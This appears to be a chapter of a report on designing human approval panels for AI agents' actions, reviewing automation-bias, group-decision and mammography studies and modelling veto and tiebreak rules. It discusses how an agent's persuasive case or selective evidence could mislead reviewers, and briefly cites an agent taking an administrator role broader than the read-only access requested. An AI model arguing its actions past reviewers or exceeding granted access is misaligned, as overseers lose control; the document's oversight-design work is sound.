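Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

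In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

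The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

In the third experiment, some participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without the bonus and feedback rejected 20.0%. Panel members can rarely get such feedback on real proposals, because a harmful action may show no effects for months, but they can get it on planted cases because the right answers are already known.

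The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A rate measured on individuals solving puzzles therefore can't be applied directly to a panel, where discussion could correct the bias or strengthen it.

### Groups that relied on the AI more

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. In the study, 326 people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and number of earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk model that some US states have used.

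Everyone first practised with feedback, on cases where the model was right 62.5% of the time. Then 93 people judged six defendants alone, and 92 groups judged six together in a chatroom. The researchers tried to form groups of three, but people dropped out, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Each group had to agree on an answer before moving on, and everyone saw the model's prediction from the start.

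| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in reliance between groups and individuals were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Groups agreed with the model more often but were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They followed 76% of the right recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 points, while individuals followed 63% and 53%, a gap of 10 points. The extra agreement hardly affected accuracy because the model was right in only 56.7% of the cases, so the losses from following more wrong recommendations nearly cancelled the gains from following more right ones.

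These effects wouldn't cancel out on an approval panel. Suppose an AI recommends approving all 1,000 proposals in the running example, and reviewers follow it at the rates in this experiment. Groups would approve about 3 more harmful proposals than individuals and refuse about 127 fewer harmless ones. Groups would do better overall unless a wrongful approval is more than about 42 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which may well be the case for actions serious enough to need a panel.

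The model seems to have influenced groups in several ways, based on their chat logs. Some groups opened by discussing its prediction, and one member's first message ended with "could go either way. machine says will." Other members formed a view from the defendant's record and cited the model as further support. Some reposted its prediction so that the group wouldn't forget it. When members couldn't persuade each other, they sometimes deferred to the model. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

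Using the model's recommendation to break ties could alone account for the extra reliance. Suppose group members leaned towards the model as often as the individuals did, independently of each other. If groups of three followed their majority and split pairs went either way equally often, over-reliance would be about 54%, almost the same as for individuals. If groups followed the model whenever their members disagreed, it would be about 84%. The observed 68% fits if groups used the model to settle a little under half of their disagreements, and the figures for correct recommendations give a similar result. Chiang and colleagues give examples of such tie-breaking but don't count how often it happened, so this calculation shows only that it would be enough to explain the extra reliance.

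The experiment can't show whether groups were more anchored than individuals, because both saw the prediction before anyone gave an answer of their own. Groups could resist the prediction when one member objected with conviction. In one case, a member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule the model. Groups that correctly overruled the model were more confident than individuals who did, at 4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale.

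In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues also compared groups by how differently their members had weighed a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge in earlier tests. The 13 most diverse groups agreed with the model 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. But the diverse groups weren't reliably more accurate, so choosing members who think differently may reduce reliance on the model without improving decisions.

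This is an early result from strangers with little expertise, and 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to groups but couldn't be placed in one. COMPAS gave only a prediction, whereas current models can also write reasons and answer questions. More recent group experiments with language models have mostly been on other questions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a model facilitated discussion in groups choosing a job candidate, and the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and Hofman, 2025) found that a model facilitator had no significant effect on the final decisions of groups choosing a city for an event. A facilitator helps members share what they know, so neither result shows whether groups still follow a wrong recommendation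 more often than individuals do.

### Groups that relied on the AI less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles to Master's students, 22 of whom worked alone and the rest in teams of four. An interface made to look like a chatbot gave prepared answers with reasons. The first nine answers were right, to build trust, and six of the remaining ten were wrong.

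All the students answered each puzzle alone before seeing the AI's answer. Teams then followed one of two procedures. AI-first teams saw the AI's answer and discussed the puzzle for two minutes. Group-first teams discussed it for one minute, gave a joint answer, saw the AI's answer and had another minute to decide.

Students in teams were significantly less likely than those working alone to give up a right answer after wrong advice. Individuals finished with 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI's 68%. In AI-first teams, the members' combined first answers were 58% right, and the teams finished with 79% right. Group-first teams rose from 50% to 75%. Group-first teams gave up fewer right answers than AI-first teams but also kept more wrong ones.

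The order of discussion and advice can't explain much of the difference between 79% and 75%. The difference is less than one puzzle per team, and AI-first teams started from a higher level and had twice as long to discuss the AI's answer. Natali and colleagues conjecture that group-first teams may have become attached to their joint answer.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why groups relied on the AI more in one and less in the other:

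| | Reoffending experiment | Logic puzzle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 93 individuals, 92 groups | 22 individuals, six or seven teams |
| Private answer before seeing the AI | No | Yes |
| Members can check an answer | No, the outcome is in the future | Often, by working through the puzzle |
| AI's accuracy | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Setting | Online chat between strangers | In person |
| What counts as relying on the AI too much | Any agreement with a wrong recommendation | Giving up a right first answer after wrong advice |

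The small sample is the simplest explanation. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their statistics fit seven (three AI-first and four group-first). Either way, one unusually strong or stubborn team could change the result. They also count each puzzle as a separate observation in their statistical tests, although answers from the same team are likely to be related.

Another plausible explanation is that puzzle answers are easier to check. If one member can demonstrate the answer to a puzzle, the others don't have to take it on trust, whereas nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises related evidence that an AI's explanations can increase individuals' over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The puzzle results give only modest support to the idea that checkability made the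 difference. Discussion before seeing the AI's answer raised the group-first teams' score from 38 of 76 puzzles to 44. If right answers had been easy to demonstrate, discussion would probably have helped more, even in one minute.

The students' private first answers may matter as much. A student who had already written down an answer had something to defend when the AI disagreed, while Chiang's participants could adopt the model's prediction without forming a view. The next section discusses whether reviewers should judge before they see a recommendation.

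These experiments can't show which difference matters most. A better test would give the same kind of groups both tasks, with and without private first answers. Until someone runs one, the larger study deserves more weight, particularly for questions that reviewers can't check. A panel should expect the AI's recommendation to have more influence on questions that resemble predicting reoffending, such as whether a new supplier will misuse the access it receives, than on questions that resemble the puzzles, such as whether a storage folder is public.

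### Advice from several AIs

An organisation might try to dilute one AI's influence by adding others. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 individuals who received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three topics: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the partner again. They predicted, read each AI's answer and reasons, and predicted again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and a language model wrote their reasons.

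With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of advisers did not significantly affect predictions of reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a larger effect. The table covers only cases where a person had three advisers and first gave a different answer from most of the advisers.

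| Task | Kept a right answer, advisers unanimous | Kept a right answer, one adviser dissented | Switched to the right answer, advisers unanimous | Switched to the right answer, one adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one of three AI advisers disagreed with the other two, people kept their own correct answers far more often but also accepted good advice less often. The dissent made them more independent but not much better at telling when the majority was wrong. With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. A three-to-two split lowered people's confidence and didn't improve their accuracy.

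Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign the disagreements at random, so the advisers probably disagreed more on difficult cases, where people have better reason to trust themselves. Some of the deference to unanimous advice was also justified. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their unanimous advice is right 93% of the time. If half of their judgments are shared (*c* = 0.5 in the earlier model of correlated errors), it is right only 76% of the time, hardly better than one adviser. Three copies of the same language model reading the same agent's summary may be closer to the second case, but a reviewer sees three matching recommendations in both.

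Private advice from an AI can also make reviewers' decisions more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decision problems. Talking to a language model brought people's decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the model's replies were sympathetic to what each person was inclined to do. If panel members each consult the same assistant before voting, their votes can be correlated even if nobody has seen anyone else's.

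### When the adviser is the agent

The advisers in these experiments were not seeking approval for their own actions, and they did not always recommend the same answer. An agent that asks for approval always recommends approval. No experiment described here tested an agent arguing for its own action, so what follows is inference.

A recommendation is evidence that a proposal is harmless only if harmful proposals are less likely to receive one. An agent recommends every action it proposes, harmful or harmless, so its recommendation doesn't change the odds. In the running example, the odds that a proposal is harmful are 1 to 49 both before and after the panel reads the recommendation. The agent may well have dropped some bad ideas before proposing anything, but the 2% rate of harmful proposals already accounts for that. A reviewer therefore isn't justified in becoming more willing to approve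 an action simply because the agent recommends it.

A separate automated check is different because it can recommend refusal. Suppose a check refuses 89% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones. The first figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check blocked, and the second is invented. If the odds that a proposal is harmful start at 1 to 49, the check's approval lowers them to about 1 to 420. Reviewers have good reason to give weight to that approval if the check performs as well on the proposals they review.

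An always-approving adviser is especially dangerous as a tiebreaker. If a panel of three follows the agent whenever its members disagree, one approval is enough to let the action through. In the running example, that rule let through more than twice as many harmful proposals as majority voting. Chiang's groups had to settle disagreements because they couldn't move on without a joint answer. An approval panel doesn't have to if it fixes its threshold in advance and treats a vote that falls short as a refusal.

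The agent also writes the case for its proposal, which can be more persuasive than a recommendation alone. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that participants making moral decisions conformed to AI recommendations with reasons about as much as they did to a human majority. They dismissed the same answers without reasons as the errors of an under-trained "soulless machine", but saw the AI that gave reasons as unbiased and rational.

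The weight reviewers give an agent's argument should depend on how much harder it is to argue convincingly for a harmful action than for a harmless one. Suppose an agent can write a convincing case for 95% of harmless proposals and 80% of harmful ones. A convincing case then lowers the odds of harm only from 1:49 to about 1:58, while approval from one independent reviewer in the running example lowers them to about 1:110. Similarly, an agent's reported confidence is useful only if past records show that it was lower for proposals that turned out to be harmful. A report of 95% confidence doesn't help reviewers if the agent reports the same figure for nearly everything it proposes.

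A persuasive argument can also mislead several reviewers at once. Suppose the agent's argument persuades each reviewer to approve 20% of proposals, whether harmful or harmless, and they judge the rest as before. Each reviewer then misses 52% of harmful proposals instead of 40%. If all three reviewers must approve and the argument persuades them on different proposals, the panel lets through 2.8 of the 20 harmful proposals. If it persuades them on the same proposals, the panel lets through 5.0, even though each reviewer still misses 52%. The second case seems more likely when all three read the same text.

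### Separating the action from the argument

A panel can limit these effects by keeping what the agent wants to do separate from what it says about it. The first part of a proposal would contain the action and its raw evidence:

- the exact command or message, including its destination
- the records, accounts or people it would affect
- the user's original instruction
- whether anyone can reverse the action, and how.

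The second part would contain the agent's summary, reasons, risk rating and confidence. In Anthropic's billing case, the first part would show the request for read-only access and the administrator role that Claude chose. A summary such as "set up billing access" would be accurate but would omit that the role gave more access than requested.

Reviewers need evidence from a source the agent can't edit. For example, if an agent reports that a deletion affects 40 rows, the approval tool should run its own count on the database, because the agent's number is part of its argument for the deletion. The agent can still influence the evidence by choosing which files to attach, so reviewers also need to be able to look up records that it didn't include.

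Removing the agent's argument would probably lead reviewers to refuse more actions that they should approve. A command that deletes a table looks alarming until someone explains that the table is a temporary copy. The agent can make that explanation checkable by linking to the record of when the copy was made and a log of what has used it since. Reviewers should give little weight to claims that nobody can check, such as an assurance that the action is low-risk, however well written they are.

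## Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation

Reviewers can judge an action before they read the agent's argument for it if the proposal keeps the two separate. In a judge-first procedure, each reviewer records a provisional judgment, then sees the AI's recommendation and may revise. In a separate-judgment procedure, the people and the AI never see each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines the two sets of answers. The judge-first procedure still relies on people to respond sensibly to advice, while the separate-judgment procedure relies on the combining rule and on how well people judge unaided.

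### Experiments that changed the order

Early experiments on judging first had mixed results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Riccardo Fogliato and two co-authors asked 531 lay people to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested. Some participants saw a statistical model's prediction from the start. Others made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this experiment detected no anchoring and no difference in accuracy. The paper also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which judging first slightly improved predictions, and one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

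In Fogliato's 2022 experiment, nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
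| Accuracy when the AI was right (least disputed findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (least disputed findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was almost the same (90% compared with 91%). With so few participants, the 4-point advantage when the AI was wrong could be due to chance.

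They changed only 70 of their 10,560 first judgments. Those 70 were 5% of the judgments that differed from the AI's. Judging first seems to have protected them from the AI's mistakes mainly by making them ignore the AI's recommendations.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start also agreed more with each other than those who judged first, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Showing the AI's output early can therefore make reviewers' errors more correlated. But radiologists who judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI's output from the start. A panel can have software compare the judgments and call in another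 person when they differ, so that it doesn't rely on reviewers to ask for help.

The AI's flags also influenced radiologists much less when the findings were critical. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 67% of the critical findings it flagged, and those who judged first reported 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. This suggests that people rely less on an AI when more is at stake. However, Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, and the participants knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

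### First judgments that people abandon

People may abandon a judgment even after writing it down. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists followed an altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and gave up a correct judgment for it in 33.9% when they judged first. Each figure comes from 180 readings, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

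These radiologists gave way far more often than the veterinary ones. One possible reason is that moving a rating by one category feels like a small concession, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to change a yes to a no. An approval is also a yes-or-no decision, but a reviewer who first rates a proposal's risk from 1 to 5 may move from 4 to 3 without feeling that anything has changed, even if 4 means refusal and 3 means approval.

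Both rates fell to about 17% when the radiologists used heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the AI. They used the heatmaps only in their last session, after reading the same mammograms twice, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

Delaying only the details of the AI's opinion seems to achieve little. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions: without AI, with all of the AI's output visible at once, and with the AI's marks on suspicious areas hidden until the radiologist clicked a button. Both AI conditions showed the AI's overall risk category from the start.

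Gommers measured how often a radiologist gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case. Where the AI's scores were good, this rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 in both AI conditions. Where its scores were poor, it fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks shown at once. These last three values are below 0.5, the result expected from guessing, because Gommers had selected cancers with low AI scores and healthy cases with high ones. A panel that sees "risk: low" at the top of a proposal probably benefits little from having the agent's reasons hidden at first.

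Seeing a person's judgment first can also sway an AI. *From tool to teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, tested 70 clinicians. Diagnoses were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual resources and no AI. When the AI went second, it often repeated what the clinician had said, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer in 48% of those cases, compared with 3% of the cases where it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. If a panel uses an AI to check proposals, the AI should therefore not have access to the reviewers' votes or comments.

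People may be more willing to contradict an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first opinions that came from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. So hiding colleagues' votes may matter at least as much as hiding the AI's recommendation.

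Another approach is to ask people narrower questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top answers made people much more accurate where the model was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy where it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A reviewer could similarly answer "Who can read this folder?" and "Does a backup exist?" before anyone asks whether to approve the action.

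### The hybrid confirmation tree

If people either ignore an AI's advice or give in to it, a panel can have them judge cases without seeing it. Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, in which one person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and all errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then

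*p* × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker sides with the AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person has to look at only 38% of cases.

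Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice in 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In 16 further comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, the tree did better in 11, about as well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

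In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, the tree was also up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of people alone and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* found a similar reduction in human judgments when an AI replaced the second radiologist, with 71% of scans no longer needing a second human reader.

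The tree's benefit depends on who breaks the ties. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better with the tree than with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but about 1 point worse when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. An organisation with one real expert could reserve that person for disputed cases.

Berger and colleagues assembled the trees from judgments that people had already made alone, so no tiebreaker knew there was a dispute, whereas a tiebreaker in real use might.

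### More accurate, but worse when the AI is wrong

For oversight, accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more than average accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of cases, so it was more accurate on average.

The difference comes from how each procedure settles disagreements. The first person and the AI disagree in about 34 of 100 typical cases. The AI is right in 21 of these and wrong in 13.

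| Disagreements in 100 cases | Tree decides correctly | Person with AI advice decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21) | 14.9 (71%) | 7.1 (34%) |
| AI wrong (13) | 6.1 (47%) | 10.4 (80%) |
| Total (34) | 21.0 | 17.5 |

The tree makes more correct decisions in total, but it stops only about 6 of the AI's 13 errors, while advised people stop about 10. On these figures, the tree does more harm than AI advice if accepting a wrong AI judgment is more than about 1.8 times as bad as overruling a right one. The break-even point is about 2.9 if calculated from the accuracy differences for all cases. For serious actions, the actual ratio of harms could be far higher than either figure.

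Advised people stop more errors than tiebreakers because an advised person who disagrees with a wrong AI has already found the right answer and only has to keep it. A tiebreaker still has to find it, on a case hard enough that the AI got it wrong. Tiebreakers agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if people's errors were independent of the AI's, so the gap suggests that people and AIs tend to find the same cases difficult. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers similarly refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check caught, but only about 5% of those it missed.

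The 80% figure doesn't mean that advised people were good at recognising bad advice. Berger and colleagues examine this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. They call the share of correct advice that people accept the hit rate, and the share of wrong advice they accept the false alarm rate. Both count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Two measures follow:

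discrimination *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. (This *c* is unrelated to the measure of correlated errors used earlier.) A *d′* of 0 means that people can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive bias means that they tend to reject advice of either kind. The average hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63. So people were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they rejected bad advice largely because they rejected most advice.

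This stubbornness lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. At the same rates, the people in the worked example would be right 75.4% of the time with AI advice. Following the AI every time would make them right 80% of the time, but they would then stop none of its errors. On an approval panel, stubbornness helps when a reviewer has correctly refused a harmful action, but it does harm when a reviewer has missed the danger and ignores a warning.

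### When the AI's judgment is the agent's own proposal

An organisation might try to apply the tree by treating the agent's proposal as the AI's judgment. But an agent recommends every action it proposes, so the procedure becomes:

1. If the first reviewer approves, the reviewer and the agent agree, and the action goes ahead.
2. If the first reviewer refuses, they disagree, and a second reviewer decides.
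3. If the second reviewer approves, the action goes ahead despite the first refusal.

It therefore takes two refusals to block an action. In the running example, each reviewer misses 40% of harmful proposals, so both refuse only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6) and 64% get through. That is 12.8 of the 20 harmful proposals, compared with 8 for one reviewer. If half of the reviewers' judgments are shared, 10.4 get through, which is still worse than one reviewer. The second person can only overturn refusals, so they can never catch a harmful proposal that the first reviewer missed. The AI Act's two-person rule avoids this problem because both people have to confirm the machine's match.

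Judging first and then reading the agent's case has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree. Suppose a lone reviewer refuses an action, reads the agent's argument, and then changes their mind as often as people did in Berger's data, which is 34% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong. Wrongful refusals would fall from 98 to about 65, but wrongful approvals would rise from 8 to 10.4. Letting the reviewer revise a refusal is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval is less than about 14 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. When a wrongful approval would be worse than that, the first refusal should stand unless the agent's case contains a new fact that somebody can check.

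A separate AI assessor changes the calculation because it can refuse a proposal. The table uses the rates assumed earlier for an automated check, which refuses 89% of harmful proposals and 5% of harmless ones, and the same cost ratios *r* as before. It also assumes that the assessor's errors are independent of the reviewers'.

| Rule | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful refusals | Cost if *r* = 5 | Cost if *r* = 50 | Cost if *r* = 200 |
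|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 8.0 | 98 | 138 | 498 | 1,698 |
| Tree, with the agent's proposal as the AI's judgment | 12.8 | 10 | 74 | 650 | 2,570 |
| Tree, with a separate assessor | 4.3 | 19 | 40 | 231 | 870 |
| Assessor alone | 2.2 | 49 | 60 | 159 | 489 |
| Assessor can block, and so can two reviewers together | 1.4 | 58 | 65 | 129 | 340 |
| Two reviewers and the assessor must all approve | 0.4 | 226 | 228 | 243 | 296 |

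With a separate assessor, the tree lets through about half as many harmful proposals as one reviewer and rejects far fewer harmless ones. It needs only about 1,150 human readings per 1,000 proposals. But at higher stakes it does worse than the assessor alone, because two reviewers who miss a danger can outvote an assessor that detected it.

Giving the assessor a veto fixes this. If a wrongful approval is between about 14 and 159 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the best rule for these three judges is to stop the action if the assessor refuses or if both reviewers do. Above 159, any single refusal should stop it. The same reasoning applies to the specialist's veto in the section on thresholds.

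Human reviewers add less protection if they miss the same harmful proposals as the assessor. Suppose each reviewer refuses only 30% of the harmful proposals that the assessor misses, instead of 60%. Requiring two human refusals to overrule the assessor's approval then lets through 2.0 harmful proposals, hardly fewer than the assessor alone. Requiring all three to approve lets through 1.1. An organisation can measure this overlap by running the assessor on its planted cases and counting how many of the assessor's misses the reviewers catch.

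### AI in Swedish breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish randomised trial that combined human and AI judgments in breast screening for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software analysed each mammogram and assigned low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The software also influenced where the radiologists looked by highlighting suspicious areas.

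| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, found after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and found that it did not. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

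The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have been diagnosed without it during the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused symptoms.

The trial supports using an AI to decide how much human attention a case gets. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and the final results showed no loss of accuracy. An approval panel could assign one reviewer to proposals that a reliable assessor rates as low-risk and several reviewers to the rest. The trial doesn't show whether radiologists should judge before they see the AI's marks, because it tested the sorting and the marks together. The software also assessed images it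 had no part in making, so the results don't apply to an agent that argues for its own action.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a preset level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading. This design suits an approval panel better than the confirmation tree does, because the AI could add scrutiny but not remove any.

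In the running example, an assessor used in this way would object to about 43 of the 1,000 proposals after both reviewers had approved them. About three of the 43 would be harmful, and the reviewers would have to work out which ones.

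## What discussion adds and what it loses

Reviewers who have to work out which of an assessor's objections are right will normally discuss them. They can exchange information ("the backup skips that folder") or verdicts ("I'd approve it"). A panel can collect verdicts by voting, without meeting. Discussion can add the most by combining facts that different people hold, which a vote can't do, but most groups in experiments do this badly.

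### A danger that no single reviewer can see

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder called "archive-2023" to free up disk space. Each of three reviewers knows one thing about the folder or its contents:

| Reviewer | What they know | Why it seems harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Storage engineer | The nightly backup skips this folder | The backup skips many folders whose contents exist elsewhere |
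| Accountant | The folder holds a copy of the 2023 invoices | The originals should be in the billing database |
| Database engineer | A colleague removed the 2023 invoices from the database last month, after copying them | A copy exists |

Together, these facts mean that the folder holds the only remaining invoices and that nobody could restore them. Any two of them still leave an innocent explanation. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts each member has point to one option, and the group can discover that another is better only if members pool their facts.

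All three reviewers would approve the deletion, so neither a veto nor hiding the votes would stop it. In the running example, three independent approvals lowered the odds of harm to 1 to 558, but here the harm is certain.

Giving more weight to confident votes fails for the same reason. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece of exonerating evidence. Each leans towards "guilty", although together they have three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

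### How often groups find the answer

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, so A looked weak to most members even though the group together had all the information.

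When every student in a group had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the facts were split among the members, only 18% of 38 groups chose A, even though the students knew that others in their group might have different information. In the groups where the way the facts were split made one rival look best, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after, and support for A fell from 25% to 20%.

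When at least three of the four members initially preferred the same candidate, the group chose that candidate in 30 of 31 cases. All seven groups that chose A despite the split had, by chance, started with at least two members who preferred A.

Many similar experiments followed, and Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decision and how many of its members' separate facts it mentioned. The correlation between decision quality and how much the discussion focused on those facts was 0.25. Mentioning each fact therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it, although careful groups may simply both share more facts and choose better.

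Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by chance, since a fact that several people know has several chances to come up. If each of three reviewers mentions any given fact 60% of the time, a fact they all know comes up in 94% of discussions, and a fact only one of them knows comes up in 60%. The folder example needs three facts, each known to only one reviewer, and all three come up in only 22% of discussions. If reviewers mentioned each fact 90% of the time, all three would come up in 73%.

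People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests a social reason as well, since members think better of each other's abilities when they hear things they already know. Experts and leaders have less need to impress, so they bring up more of what only they know. On an approval panel, the newest member may be the least likely to mention an odd fact about a folder.

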